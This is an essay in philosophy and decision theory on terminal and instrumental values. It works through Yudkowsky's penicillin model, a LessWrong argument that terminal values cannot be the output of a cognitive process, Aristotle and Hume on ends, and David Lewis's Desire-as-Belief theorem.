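# Terminal and instrumental values, and whether terminal values can be the output of a cognitive process

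## What terminal and instrumental values are

An instrumental value is something an agent wants because the agent believes it leads to something else it wants. A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake. An agent is anything that chooses between actions, including people, animals and some machines. A machine's terminal values are also called final goals. *Terminal Value*, a wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum by JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek, gives the example of a student who studies only to qualify for a profession. The job is the student's terminal value, and good grades are a means to it. Philosophers have long made the same distinction in terms of ends and means.

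Learning clearly changes instrumental values. For example, a patient who learns that a medicine does nothing stops wanting it. It is much less clear whether learning or reasoning can produce or change a terminal value. According to a well-known argument, no cognitive process (a mental process that takes information or other mental states as input and outputs a mental state) produces one. How widely that argument applies depends on exactly what the two kinds of value are, which everyday speech doesn't make clear.

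### A sister with pneumonia

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, attributes part of the confusion between the two to the verb "want". A brother whose sister has pneumonia wants to save her life, and he wants to give her penicillin, but these are different kinds of want. He wants to give her the penicillin because he expects it to cure her. If he expected it to melt her into a puddle, he would fight just as hard to keep it away from her. His wish that she live doesn't depend on a prediction of that kind.

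But suppose her survival would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. He would then withhold the penicillin, in tears, so it seems that he wanted her survival, too, only on condition of what it led to. Yudkowsky thinks common sense should reject that conclusion, and he switches from English to a small mathematical model.

The model consists of a list of outcomes (the sister lives, the sister dies), a list of actions (give penicillin, withhold it), a utility function and a conditional probability function. The utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it, 1 if the sister lives and 0 if she dies. The conditional probability function represents the agent's beliefs about what each action would bring about. The agent believes she has a 0.9 probability of living with penicillin and 0.3 without it.

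To score an action, the agent takes the utility of each possible outcome, weights it by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results. The total is the action's expected utility:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $o$ runs over the outcomes, $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of the outcome given the action, and $U(o)$ is the outcome's utility. For the sister:

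$$EU(\text{give}) = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$$

$$EU(\text{withhold}) = 0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0 = 0.3$$

The agent picks the action with the highest total, so the brother gives her the penicillin.

Suppose he now comes to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia and that going without it is the cure. Yudkowsky gives no numbers for this case, but we can swap the earlier ones, so that she lives with probability 0.3 if he gives the drug and 0.9 if he doesn't. The expected utilities swap too, so he withholds it. Giving penicillin was 0.6 better than withholding it and is now 0.6 worse, but her survival still has utility 1.

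A change of belief does not change the utility function in this calculation because the function is an input to the model and no step alters it. Yudkowsky claims only that, given a fixed utility function, instrumental values depend strictly on beliefs about facts. The calculation does not show whether anything in a real mind stays fixed in this way.

The model can handle the black hole because its outcomes don't lead to further outcomes. "She recovers and then the Earth disappears" is a single outcome with its own utility, presumably a very low one. The brother can want her survival for its own sake and still give it up when the outcome as a whole is bad enough.

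It also clarifies an old dispute about selfishness. Some philosophers claim that a mother who helps her son wants only the happy belief that he is doing well. In the model, her utility function would then assign value only to her own states of mind, and she would be very unlikely to die pushing him out of the path of a truck. Yet mothers might well do that. A philosopher might reply that she must have attached great importance to the decision, but this confuses the expected utility of an action with the utility of an outcome. The model's agent always chooses the action with the highest expected utility, by definition, whichever outcomes it cares about. The mother has to imagine her son alive in order to choose, but her goal is his survival rather than the experience of imagining it.

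### Why instrumental values drop out, and how they come back

The model's four parts include no instrumental values, because actions lead directly to outcomes with no events in between. Throwing a rock at an apple tree is an action and the apple on the ground is an outcome, but the model leaves out the rock's flight and its impact on the branch. Similarly, in the penicillin example, the number that fell from 0.9 to 0.3 was the expected utility of an action. The model has no entry for the state of having penicillin in her blood, which the brother would want as a step toward a cure.

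Such stages come back once the agent represents which events cause which others. If some state B tends to lead to C however B comes about, an agent that wants C can first look for such a B, then for an action that leads to B. B then has instrumental value. C may be a term in the utility function or another stage on the way to one.

Instrumental values reduce the amount of searching an agent must do. Suppose a plan takes ten steps, with ten options at each step. The bare model compares all $10^{10}$ (ten billion) plans. An agent that knows it should pass through B at the halfway point, and that any way of reaching B will do, can search $10^5$ routes to B and another $10^5$ from B onward, or 200,000 in all. Yudkowsky accordingly calls instrumental value "purely an aid to the efficient computation of plans". An agent with unlimited computing power would not need instrumental values, but it would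 still need a utility function to rank the ten billion plans.

This shortcut sometimes fails. Someone going to the supermarket for chocolate wants to get into the car, but not by ripping off the door with a steam shovel. And if the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket, there is no point in getting into the car. The planner then has to discard the stored value and reconsider the consequences. People rarely get this wrong about cars, but Yudkowsky thinks they do in abstract argument. For example, someone may insist that a creature that cared only about spreading its genes would starve unless it also had a terminal value for eating, when it would in fact eat because eating helps it spread its genes.

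One reader of the essay drew a more radical conclusion, that perhaps every value is instrumental. A chess program looks some moves ahead, scores the positions it finds there, and stops, so those positions are "terminal" only in the sense that the search ends at them. Human life has no checkmate, the reader argued, so a terminal value may be just the point where a person has chosen to stop calculating. Another reader replied that the only terminal positions for a chess-playing agent are wins, losses and draws, and that a terminal value depends on what the agent prefers, not on where its search stops. JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek likewise say that a program that maximizes the value of its pieces three turns ahead is pursuing an instrumental value, with winning as the implicit terminal one.

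The answer is right for the model, whose utility function is explicit, but it is harder to apply to people. The best available test is to ask whether a person would still want something if it didn't have the expected consequence. A voter who favors a gun ban in order to reduce crime should lose interest in the ban on learning that it would not reduce crime. Reducing crime is probably not a terminal value for her either, since she wants it for the sake of human lives and happiness. The test is fallible, however. Yudkowsky warns that people can't list their whole network of values and that misleading dilemmas can distort the inquiry. People can also keep wanting something out of habit after they lose the belief that first made them want it. JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek go further, saying it is unknown whether humans have terminal values clearly distinct from their instrumental ones.

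### How evidence changes a belief

The example stipulates that the brother changed his mind about penicillin. A Bayesian agent, the kind that Yudkowsky's model idealizes, changes its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

Suppose the 0.9 figure holds only if the bacteria are an ordinary strain. Penicillin does nothing against a resistant strain, so the sister would have the same 0.3 chance as without it. The brother thinks the strain is resistant with probability 0.2. This is his prior, the probability he holds before seeing the evidence. A laboratory then runs a test, which comes back positive. The test is positive for 80% of resistant strains and, by mistake, for 20% of ordinary ones. Each of these two figures is a likelihood, the probability of the evidence if one of the hypotheses is true.

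Picture a hundred patients like her. Twenty have the resistant strain, and 16 of those test positive. Eighty have the ordinary strain, and 16 of those test positive too. Half of the positives are therefore resistant, and 0.5 is the brother's posterior, the probability he should hold once the evidence is in. As a formula:

$$P(\text{resistant} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8} = 0.5$$

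The new belief lowers the expected utility of giving penicillin. Before the test, it was $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78$. After the test, it is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.6$. The expected utility of withholding the drug is still 0.3, so he still gives it to her, but he has less reason to than before.

Bayes's rule works on hypotheses that make some observations more probable than others, such as "The strain is resistant." It doesn't work on the 1 that the brother's utility function assigns to her survival, because that number assigns no probability to any test result. But the brother does have this utility function, which is a fact about him, and a friend who watched what he did could gather evidence about it in the ordinary way.

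### Wanted for its own sake, or valuable in itself

Many writers use "intrinsic value" as another name for terminal value, as JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek do in their opening line. This confuses two questions that the philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1983) separates in *Two Distinctions in Goodness*. The first is whether people value a thing for its own sake, as an end, or for the sake of something else, as a means. The second is where the thing's goodness comes from. An intrinsically good thing has its value in itself, and an extrinsically good thing gets its value from another source. In a passage that Pakaluk (2007) reproduces in *Distinguished Distinctions*, Korsgaard writes that calling something intrinsically good describes "the location or source of the goodness" and not how anyone values it.

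The way a person values a thing can easily differ from the kind of value the thing has. *Objective and Unconditioned Value* (Langton 2007) describes a miser who values money for its own sake, although money is good only for what it buys, and a child who values a tattered teddy bear for its own sake, although the bear has no value at all. A thing can also have instrumental value that nobody values it for, as penicillin did for millennia before anyone knew of it. Langton uses the penicillin case against Korsgaard, who had reserved the word "instrumental" for ways of valuing, and amends the scheme so that a thing can have instrumental value whether or not anyone values it.

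The two distinctions correspond to different questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes someone who keeps asking why a thing is good. Helping people in need is good because it satisfies their needs, which is good, perhaps, because it brings them pleasure, and eventually the answer has to be that something just is good. Some philosophers disagree. Monroe Beardsley held that all value is extrinsic, and John Dewey held that what is an end in one context is a means in another. If the miser is asked why money is good, his answer should go on to the things it buys, but if he is asked what he wants it for, he has no further answer because he wants money for its own sake.

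But people can value a thing neither purely as a means nor purely as an end. Langton's Rudolph values his wedding ring because of its connection with his marriage, not for its effects or purely for its own sake. Korsgaard's example of a mixed case is a mink coat. People who want one won't trade it for a plastic parka that keeps out the cold better, and they may list it with travel and peace of mind among the things they have always wanted. Yet nobody would care about coats if humans didn't feel the cold. Tucker replies in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat* that the coat can't be good as an end, because its goodness depends on its usefulness, and a useful thing owes its value to the value of something else. He would attribute such cases to sentimental value.

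Tucker's argument is about what value the coat has. Even if it succeeds, some people may want a mink coat and would still want it in a warm climate with nobody to impress. For them the coat is a terminal value in the sense used from here on, which follows Korsgaard's first distinction, not her second. In this sense, a terminal value is whatever an agent wants for its own sake, whether or not it is worth wanting, so the miser's money and the child's bear are also terminal values.

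## The argument that no cognitive process produces terminal values

The argument comes from a short comment under Wei Dai's post *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (2009) on the forum LessWrong. Dai asked why human preferences divide into beliefs and values at all. He wrote that it seems obvious that they do, but much less obvious why. He thought the question important because people treat the two so differently. We think a belief can be right or wrong, but doubt whether a value can.

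Dai's most dramatic example was Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that works out what an idealized humanity would want. The AI would replace people's wrong beliefs with right ones but treat their values with much more respect, so it would matter a great deal which parts of a person count as beliefs. Dai later added that if it doesn't matter where the line between beliefs and values is drawn, that looks like an argument against the proposal.

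Dai turned the puzzle into two questions about expected utility. One was why human preferences fit a utility function. They do only if they satisfy an axiom called Independence, which requires that a person's preferences about what happens in one possible world don't depend on what happens in the others. Suppose a coin flip decides which fruit a woman gets. If she prefers an apple to an orange on heads when tails gives her an apple, she must also prefer it when tails gives her an orange. Only then can she score each possible world separately and take a weighted average. Dai thought that people roughly satisfy Independence, but he couldn't say why. Yudkowsky had argued that people who violated it would become money pumps, paying for a series of trades that left them where they began. Dai replied that this seems to require circular preferences, and that preferences can violate Independence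 without being circular.

Dai also asked why people divide their preferences into beliefs and values the way they do, since Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong writer, had shown that other divisions fit the same preferences. Dai wondered whether the human division was an accident of evolution, though he didn't claim this was likely. Tim Tyler answered that it was no accident, because creatures that pursue their biological goals without revising them leave more descendants. Another reader suggested that beliefs are easier to use in inference and planning when no values are mixed into them.

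Silas Barta doubted that people make the division at all. He asked readers to imagine defending the view that global warming is unlikely to cause serious problems but that governments should tax carbon heavily anyway, as insurance. The position is consistent, but he expected it to be very hard to communicate, because people treat a claim about the facts as taking a side on what to do.

### The comment, step by step

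The author of the argument, whom LessWrong lists only as anonymous, began by admitting that some of the discussion was too difficult to follow. The commenter thought that Dai needed to say which kind of value he meant, since terminal values obviously differ from beliefs and instrumental values don't. The reasoning has six steps:

1. Beliefs are inputs to decision-making, and terminal values may be inputs as well.
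2. Beliefs are also outputs, because belief-forming processes produce them from perceptions.
3. If a cognitive process had produced a value, that value wouldn't be terminal.
4. So no cognitive process produces terminal values, which makes them very different from beliefs.
5. Instrumental values are beliefs about the best values to have for reaching one's terminal goals, so the processes that produce beliefs, or similar ones, produce them too.
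6. But instrumental values only start out that way, and some or all of them "end up becoming terminal values".

The only support for step 3 is the phrase "or they wouldn't be terminal", so the commenter evidently took it to be true by definition. But step 6 seems to contradict it. For example, a woman who fosters a boy for the allowance may at first want him to be healthy because she believes the agency will stop paying her if he isn't. A few years later, she may want him to be healthy for his own sake and be willing to go on caring for him without the money. By the commenter's account, a cognitive process produced her original want, and that want has become a terminal value.

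The commenter could reply that thinking produced the want, but that something else, such as habit, made it terminal. But neither the comment nor the model in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* explains how that change would happen. No step in the model turns an expected utility into a utility, so if the foster mother's want did become terminal, the model could describe her before and after the change but not the change itself.

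### Three readings

Whether step 6 is fatal depends on what "the output of a cognitive process" means. On the derivation reading, the claim is that an agent does not infer a terminal value from other values together with beliefs about means. On the origin reading, no cognitive process caused the agent to have its terminal values. On the revision reading, evidence and reasoning cannot give an agent grounds to change its terminal values.

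One of these claims can be true while another is false. The foster mother no longer infers her concern for the boy from her wish for the allowance, so the derivation reading holds for her. But she came to care about him by watching him, listening to him and remembering what he told her. Those are cognitive processes, so the origin reading looks false. Neither fact settles whether she could ever learn something that gave her a reason to stop caring.

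The phrase "or they wouldn't be terminal" supports the derivation reading. If the brother had inferred his wish for his sister's survival the way he inferred his wish to give her penicillin, he would want her survival for what it led to, so it wouldn't be a terminal value.

Even here, the words "about means" are essential. Suppose a man wants every child to be safe, for the child's own sake, and then learns that there is a child in the burning house next door. He infers that he wants this child to be safe. This child is one of the children he already cared about, so he doesn't want the child's safety as a means to the safety of children in general. He has inferred a terminal value from another value and a belief about what that value covers, rather than a belief about how to achieve something.

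The origin reading needs the extra premise that cognitive processes can produce wants only by working out means to ends. The definition of a terminal value doesn't imply this. Whether someone wants a thing for its own sake depends on what the want depends on now. The test is whether they would still want the thing without its expected consequences, regardless of how the want began. Similarly, a mathematician doesn't derive an axiom from the other axioms of her system, but she may have chosen it after years of thought about which theorems it would let her prove.

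A defender of the origin reading could narrow the claim to a creature's first values. An infant that liked and disliked nothing might have no way to learn to like anything, so perhaps some values must come from its genes. This is plausible, but it would show only that some terminal values have no cognitive origin. Others, such as the foster mother's concern for the boy, could still be learned.

The revision reading depends on the premise that the only reason to stop wanting something is that it doesn't lead to something else one wants. Terminal values could still change, for example through a blow to the head, but the blow wouldn't justify the change. One common argument for the reading starts from the gap between facts and values. In *The Relationship of Beliefs and Values*, Walter attributes to the philosopher David Hume the rule that an evaluation follows only from premises that already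 contain one, stated or hidden. Walter himself rejects a sharp division between facts and values.

But even if the rule is correct, it only rules out deducing a value from facts alone. Most people have several terminal values and can use one as a premise in an argument for changing another. For example, a manager who values both fairness and her family's success for their own sakes may notice how often she favors her nephew and conclude that she should care less about his career. Yudkowsky's idealized agent could not reason this way, because its utility function has already weighed fairness against family in every possible outcome. The revision reading is therefore most plausible for an agent with a complete utility function, which people probably don't have.

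### Aristotle's doctor

The derivation reading appears in Book III, chapter 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where Aristotle writes that people deliberate about what serves their ends and not about the ends themselves. A doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade. They take the end as given and ask how to reach it. If there are several ways, they look for the easiest and best. If there is only one, they ask how to bring that about, and continue until they reach something they can do now. Aristotle compares this to a geometer who works backward from a figure to the lines he must draw first. If people reach a step that is impossible, such as getting money that can't be got, they give up the plan.

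This is the same backward search that produces instrumental values in Yudkowsky's essay. Aristotle is describing how a single search works, and an end that is fixed in one deliberation need not be fixed in others. A doctor treating a patient takes healing as given, but may once have deliberated for months about whether to become a doctor.

Aristotle's phrase for what people deliberate about is also broader than the usual translation, "means". The literal translation is "the things toward the ends", which can include the parts of an end as well as its causes. A cook who decides that a good dinner should include soup is choosing a part of the dinner. If people can deliberate in this way about what a good life consists of, they can reach conclusions about what to want for its own sake while taking the good life as given.

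Aristotle also explains how people acquire their ends. In Book II he says that people acquire a good character by habit, becoming just by doing just things, and in Book VI that virtue makes the goal right while practical wisdom finds what leads to it. It's debatable how much thinking this training involves, but a child who learns which acts his teachers praise, and why, is at least partly using cognitive processes. Aristotle's claim that a doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal is therefore compatible with the doctor's ends having a cognitive origin.

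### Hume and the chain of "why?"

Hume comes closer to the revision reading. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (Book 2, Part 3, Section 3), he argues that reason alone never moves anyone to act, and he calls it "the slave of the passions". A merchant adds up his accounts with another man to find out what he owes, and the total affects what he does only because he already wants to settle the debt. Reasoning about causes works similarly. When people expect pain or pleasure from something, their aversion or desire extends to whatever they find to be its causes.

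So far, this is a theory of instrumental values. But Hume also argues that a passion, unlike a belief, doesn't represent any state of the world. He says his anger no more refers to another object than his being thirsty, sick, or more than five feet tall does. A passion therefore can't be false, and reason can oppose it only by correcting a belief that accompanies it. A man may stop longing for a fruit when he learns that it isn't delicious, or give up a plan when he learns that it won't work.

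Hume doesn't need to claim that anger refers to nothing, which is odd because people are usually angry with someone about something. The brother's wish that his sister live is about her, but if she died, her death would show only that his belief in her recovery was mistaken, not that his wish was. This difference is the best support in Hume's texts for the revision reading, and it doesn't depend on "or they wouldn't be terminal".

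Hume's other argument, in Appendix I of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), is a regress. If you ask a man why he exercises, he will say that he wants to stay healthy. If you ask why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful. If you ask why he hates pain, he can't give a reason. He might instead say that he needs health for his work, work for money and money for pleasure, but that chain also ends. One thing can't always be the reason for wanting another, so people must want something for its own sake. Aristotle argues similarly in Book I of the *Ethics* that if people chose everything for the sake of something else, their desire would be empty.

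The argument assumes that the chain doesn't run in a circle. Perhaps the man wants health for his work, work for money and money for his health. Suppose each is worth only what it leads to, and each leads to the next with probability 0.9. Writing $v$ for how much he values each:

$$v_{\text{health}} = 0.9\,v_{\text{work}} = 0.9^2\,v_{\text{money}} = 0.9^3\,v_{\text{health}} \approx 0.73\,v_{\text{health}}$$

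The only number equal to 73% of itself is zero, so he would have no reason to want any of them. If every step were certain, any number would satisfy the equation, and the circle wouldn't determine how much he wanted his health, or whether he wanted it at all. Hume is therefore right that instrumental values need at least one value from outside the chain of means. A man might go around the circle out of habit, but then he wouldn't want each thing only for what he expected it to lead to.

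It doesn't follow that the stopping point is permanent. Let $T(v,t)$ mean that $v$ is one of the agent's terminal values at time $t$. Hume's regress supports the first of these statements, and a fixed terminal value requires the second:

$$\forall t\,\exists v\; T(v,t) \qquad\qquad \exists v\,\forall t\; T(v,t)$$

The first is that the agent has some terminal value at every time, and the second is that there is one terminal value the agent has at every time. Suppose Hume's man takes up running at thirty because he hates the pain of being sick, and at forty he runs because he loves running. His chain of reasons stops at pain when he is thirty and at running when he is forty, so it stops somewhere each time, as Hume says it must.

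In the comments on Dai's post, Tyler claimed that separating an agent's utility function from its beliefs shows which part of the agent is fixed. Richard Kennaway replied that no part of a biological agent is fixed, and asked Tyler whether his utility function was the same as it had been ten years earlier, or before he was born. Tyler's claim is true of the model, but he would need evidence about people to apply it to them.

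Hume thought that reasoning could influence what people value. In Section I of the same *Enquiry*, he says that people often need a great deal of reasoning before they can feel the proper sentiment toward a work of art, and that "a false relish may frequently be corrected by argument and reflection". He thought much the same of moral beauty. In his view, people make the final judgment by sentiment, but reasoning can help cause that sentiment. This is hard to reconcile with the origin reading, even though Hume says in Appendix I that reason can never account for our ultimate ends.

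### Priors are starting points too

The anonymous commenter contrasts terminal values with beliefs, which belief-forming processes produce from perceptions. But some beliefs also depend on other things. One participant in the discussion said he was often willing to change his beliefs to get what he valued, for instance by adopting a groundless belief held by people he wanted as friends. Another said he couldn't, because anyone who had to try to believe something already disbelieved it. The first replied that it takes time, repetition, and family and friends who all profess the same thing.

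Even an ideal reasoner's beliefs don't come from perception alone. The brother's belief about the resistant strain after the laboratory test depended partly on his prior of 0.2. That prior was an input and, by definition, didn't come from the test result.

That last clause has the same form as the commenter's argument, and it doesn't show that the 0.2 has no cognitive origin. The brother may have worked it out from last year's hospital statistics, which would make it the posterior of an earlier calculation. Calling a probability a prior describes only its role in one calculation, just as calling a value terminal, on the derivation reading, describes only how it relates to the agent's other wants.

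The commenter therefore compares a starting point with a result. A fairer comparison matches starting points with starting points:

| | What the agent starts with | What the agent works out |
|---|---|---|
| What is true | Prior | Posterior |
| What to do | Utility function | Expected utility |

A terminal value then corresponds to a prior, and an expected utility corresponds to an ordinary belief. The expected utility of giving penicillin, for example, fell after the positive test. Nesov made a related point in the discussion, saying that an agent's beliefs correspond to its state of knowledge and that "both utility and prior" don't update in expected utility maximization. An ideal Bayesian agent can keep the same probability function $P$ and utility function $U$ all its life. It believes a hypothesis $h$ with probability $P(h \mid e_1)$ after evidence $e_1$, and with probability $P(h \mid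 e_1, e_2)$ after further evidence $e_2$.

There is an important difference, however. Evidence can swamp a prior, which means that it can outweigh the prior so heavily that the starting point hardly matters. It can't do this to a utility function. Go back to before the first test, when the brother thought the strain was resistant with probability 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose an enemy of the family thinks it is resistant with probability 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. The laboratory tests five samples, with independent errors, and all five come back negative. A negative result is four times as probable from an ordinary strain as from a resistant one, so each result divides the odds of resistance by 4, and all five together divide them by $4^5 = 1024$:

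$$\text{brother: } \frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1}{1024} = \frac{1}{4096} \qquad\qquad \text{enemy: } \frac{4}{1} \times \frac{1}{1024} = \frac{1}{256}$$

The brother now gives resistance a probability of less than 0.0003 and the enemy gives it less than 0.004, so both are nearly certain that penicillin would work. But suppose the enemy's utility function assigns 1 to the sister's death and 0 to her survival. Then the brother gives her the penicillin because he expects it to save her, and the enemy would withhold it for the same reason. More tests would bring their beliefs even closer together without changing their utilities.

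This helps to explain why beliefs seem more objective than values, which is why the question mattered to Dai. People who start with different priors often end up agreeing. A participant in the discussion suggested that evolution may also have favored shared priors and left most human differences to the utility function, because shared priors make it easier to share information. If two people have the same prior and trust each other, one can accept the other's posterior without going through all the evidence.

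But evidence doesn't swamp every prior. If the enemy had given the ordinary strain a probability of zero, no test result could have raised it, because Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior. The five negative results brought the two together only because both agreed about how often the test goes wrong. If the enemy had believed that the laboratory had switched its labels, so that "negative" meant resistant, the same results would have driven them further apart. And when two hypotheses predict the same observations, evidence never changes their relative odds. "Penicillin kills ordinary strains" and "Penicillin kills ordinary strains until the year 2100" make the same predictions about every test before 2100. Someone who starts out thinking the second is more likely will still think so until then, however many patients recover.

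Most people would still say that this person is being unreasonable. If they are right, a prior can be open to criticism even when no evidence counts against it, and a terminal value might be too. Some Bayesians disagree, and think that all priors that obey the laws of probability are equally reasonable. They can treat priors and utility functions alike. Anyone who thinks that some priors are bad but that no terminal values are mistaken needs another difference between the two. Hume offers one, since a prior is about how the world is and can fit it well or badly, whereas on his view a passion does not represent the world. But this difference wouldn't hold if wanting something were a way of believing that it is good.

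## Whether wanting something could be believing that it is good: David Lewis's theorem

If a terminal value were a belief about what is good, wanting a friend's happiness for its own sake would be believing that her happiness is good. A belief-forming process would have produced that terminal value, and evidence could correct it. Philosophers who side with Hume reply that beliefs and desires do different jobs, so no belief could be a desire.

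### The shopper and the detective

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man who goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists should end up the same. If the shopping list has butter on it and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't fix it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list. If the detective wrote "butter", the mistake is in the detective's list, and he should change it to "margarine".

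Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief, like the detective's list, should fit the world, and a person whose belief doesn't fit should change the belief. A desire is more like the shopping list. A woman who wants her room warm and finds it cold has a reason to light the fire, but no reason to stop wanting it warm.

Michael Smith built an argument on this difference in "The Humean Theory of Motivation" (1987). According to the theory, whatever moves a person to act includes both a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. Smith defines the two states by what happens when a person perceives that some proposition p is false. A belief that p tends to go away, whereas a desire that p tends to persist and disposes the person to make p true. Smith argues that anyone who acts for a reason has a goal, and that having a goal means being in the kind of state that persists,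 which is a desire, so belief alone does not move anyone to act.

The usual reply is that one state might be both a desire that p and a belief that p *is good*. No state could both go away and persist when a person perceives that p is false, but this one wouldn't need to. Suppose a nurse sees that a child hasn't eaten. Her perception doesn't count against her belief that it would be good for the child to eat, and her desire to feed the child persists too. But if she learns that the child is about to have an anaesthetic, she has evidence against the belief, and nothing in Smith's definitions prevents the same evidence from removing the desire.

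A better objection is that people often have the belief without the desire. A depressed man may still believe that it would be good to see his friends, and not want to see them. If the belief and the desire were a single state, he couldn't lose one and keep the other. A defender can limit the claim to rational people, whose desires match their beliefs about what is good, and say that depression has made the man less than fully rational. Smith's theory is compatible even with this narrower claim. *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2016) quotes his remark that Humeans need not deny that rationality requires certain beliefs and desires to occur together. Direction of fit therefore doesn't rule out the narrower claim, which David Lewis tried to refute with a proof.

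### Desire as Belief

Lewis defends Hume's side in *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted 1999), which opens with an example that seems to count against it. Your philosophy department must choose between two candidates, Meane and Neiss. Neiss is your old friend, sensible and easy to work with. Meane is the opposite, but he is slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe it would be good, all things considered, if he got the job. Your belief seems to have moved you against your desires.

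Lewis answers that some desires are warm, like your wish to have Neiss as a colleague, and others are cold, like your wish to hire the best candidate, but both kinds can move people. Since he counts any state that moves someone as a desire, his opponents can't refute him by finding an action with no desire behind it. They have to claim that some of these states are beliefs, or at least that some beliefs always bring a desire with them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon hold a view of this sort, on which judging something good can lead a person to act independently of any earlier desire.

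Lewis states the opposing view as an equation. Let $A$ be a proposition, such as "Neiss gets the job", and let $\mathring{A}$, pronounced "A-halo", be the proposition that it would be good if $A$ were true. The thesis that he calls Desire as Belief is that a rational agent wants $A$ exactly as much as she believes $\mathring{A}$:

$$V(A) = P(\mathring{A})$$

$P$ is her probability function, and $V(A)$ is the desirability of $A$ to her, on a scale from 0 to 1. Desirability is expected utility, as in the earlier penicillin example, extended from actions to all propositions.

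The equation has to hold for every proposition and whatever the agent learns, or the match between desire and belief would be a coincidence. Lewis also meant it to cover a single state that is both a belief and a desire. Hájek and Pettit (2004) quote him in a footnote to *Desire Beyond Belief* as saying that he sees no difference between desires necessarily connected to beliefs and states that are "at once beliefs and desires".

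### The theorem

Lewis's original proof shows that, if the equation holds, no piece of evidence can change both how probable an agent thinks $A$ is and how much she wants it. Yet evidence does this all the time. Piller's *Doing What Is Best* reproduces Lewis's example. Stanley has often escaped the anger of some pirates by claiming to be an orphan. The moralistic Frederic learns that Stanley is no orphan. This makes him think the pirates are more likely to be angry with Stanley, because they will soon find out too. It also makes him want their anger more, because he thinks Stanley deserves it.

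In *Desire as belief II* (1996, reprinted 1999), Lewis gives a simpler proof. It starts from the claim that learning $A$ does not change the desirability of $A$, which Bradley and Stefánsson call Invariance. $V(A)$ is an average over the outcomes in which $A$ is true, so an agent who rules out all the other outcomes has no reason to change it. Write $P_A$ and $V_A$ for her probabilities and desirabilities after she learns $A$. If Desire as Belief holds both before and after, then

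$$P(\mathring{A}) = V(A) = V_A(A) = P_A(\mathring{A}) = P(\mathring{A} \mid A)$$

The outer equalities between desirability and probability are the thesis, the middle one is Invariance, and the last is Bayes' rule. Together they imply that $\mathring{A}$ is independent of $A$, which means that nothing is ever evidence for or against its own goodness. This is already hard to believe. Piller imagines that John will come to a party only if he is in a good mood, in which case the party will be a success. John's arrival is then evidence that his coming is good.

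A defender might hope that rational people's beliefs happen to be independent in this way. But even if they are, ordinary learning can destroy the independence. Suppose you missed the department's meeting and don't know whether Neiss got the job or whether it would be good if he did. You give each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4. A reliable colleague then passes you in the corridor and says, "If they didn't hire Neiss, they should have." You have learned that either $A$ or $\mathring{A}$ is true, which rules out one combination and leaves the other three equally probable:

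| | Before the remark | After the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Neiss got the job, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Neiss got the job, and that is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Neiss didn't get the job, but it would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Neiss didn't get the job, and it would not have been good | 1/4 | 0 |

Before the remark, the probability that it is good for Neiss to get the job was 1/2, and it was also 1/2 given that he got it. After the remark, the two figures differ:

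$$P(\mathring{A}) = \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{3} = \frac{2}{3} \qquad\qquad P(\mathring{A} \mid A) = \frac{1/3}{1/3 + 1/3} = \frac{1}{2}$$

According to Desire as Belief, the degree to which you now want Neiss to have the job should be 2/3. Suppose you then see his name on an office door. The probability that his appointment is good falls to 1/2, so the degree to which you want it should also fall to 1/2. But by Invariance, seeing his name can't change how much you want it. No rational agent can satisfy all these requirements, except in trivial cases, such as when the agent was already certain about the relevant propositions. Lewis wouldn't give up Bayes' rule, so he rejected Desire as Belief.

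### Believing that it would be good if it happened

Huw Price had already given a more natural counterexample in "Defending Desire-as-Belief" (1989), and he used it to repair the thesis. Price imagines that only money makes him happy and that he is the sole heir of his Aunt Agatha, who is wealthy from time to time. He would consider her death this year good if and only if he would inherit a fortune, which he won't if there is a recession. But she would hate to die during a recession, so she would try to stay alive through one.

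Suppose that a recession is as likely as not, and that she has a 10% chance of dying this year if there is one and a 30% chance if there isn't. (These numbers are for illustration.) The probability that her death would be good is the probability that there is no recession, which is 1/2. But if she does die, there is probably no recession:

$$P(\text{no recession} \mid \text{she dies}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = \frac{3}{4}$$

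Someone who cares only about the money should want her death to degree 3/4, since that is his chance of a fortune if it happens. So Price proposes that the desirability of $A$ equals the probability that $A$ is good *given* $A$:

$$V(A) = P(\mathring{A} \mid A)$$

This gives the right answer about Aunt Agatha, and it removes the contradiction about Neiss. The conditional probability is 1/2 before the colleague's remark, after it, and after you see the name on the door.

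Piller objects that someone who is certain that whatever happens is good would have to give both $A$ and its opposite a desirability of 1, even if he thinks each only half likely. This objection is weak, because such a person has no reason to prefer either, and equal desirabilities are a fair description of his indifference.

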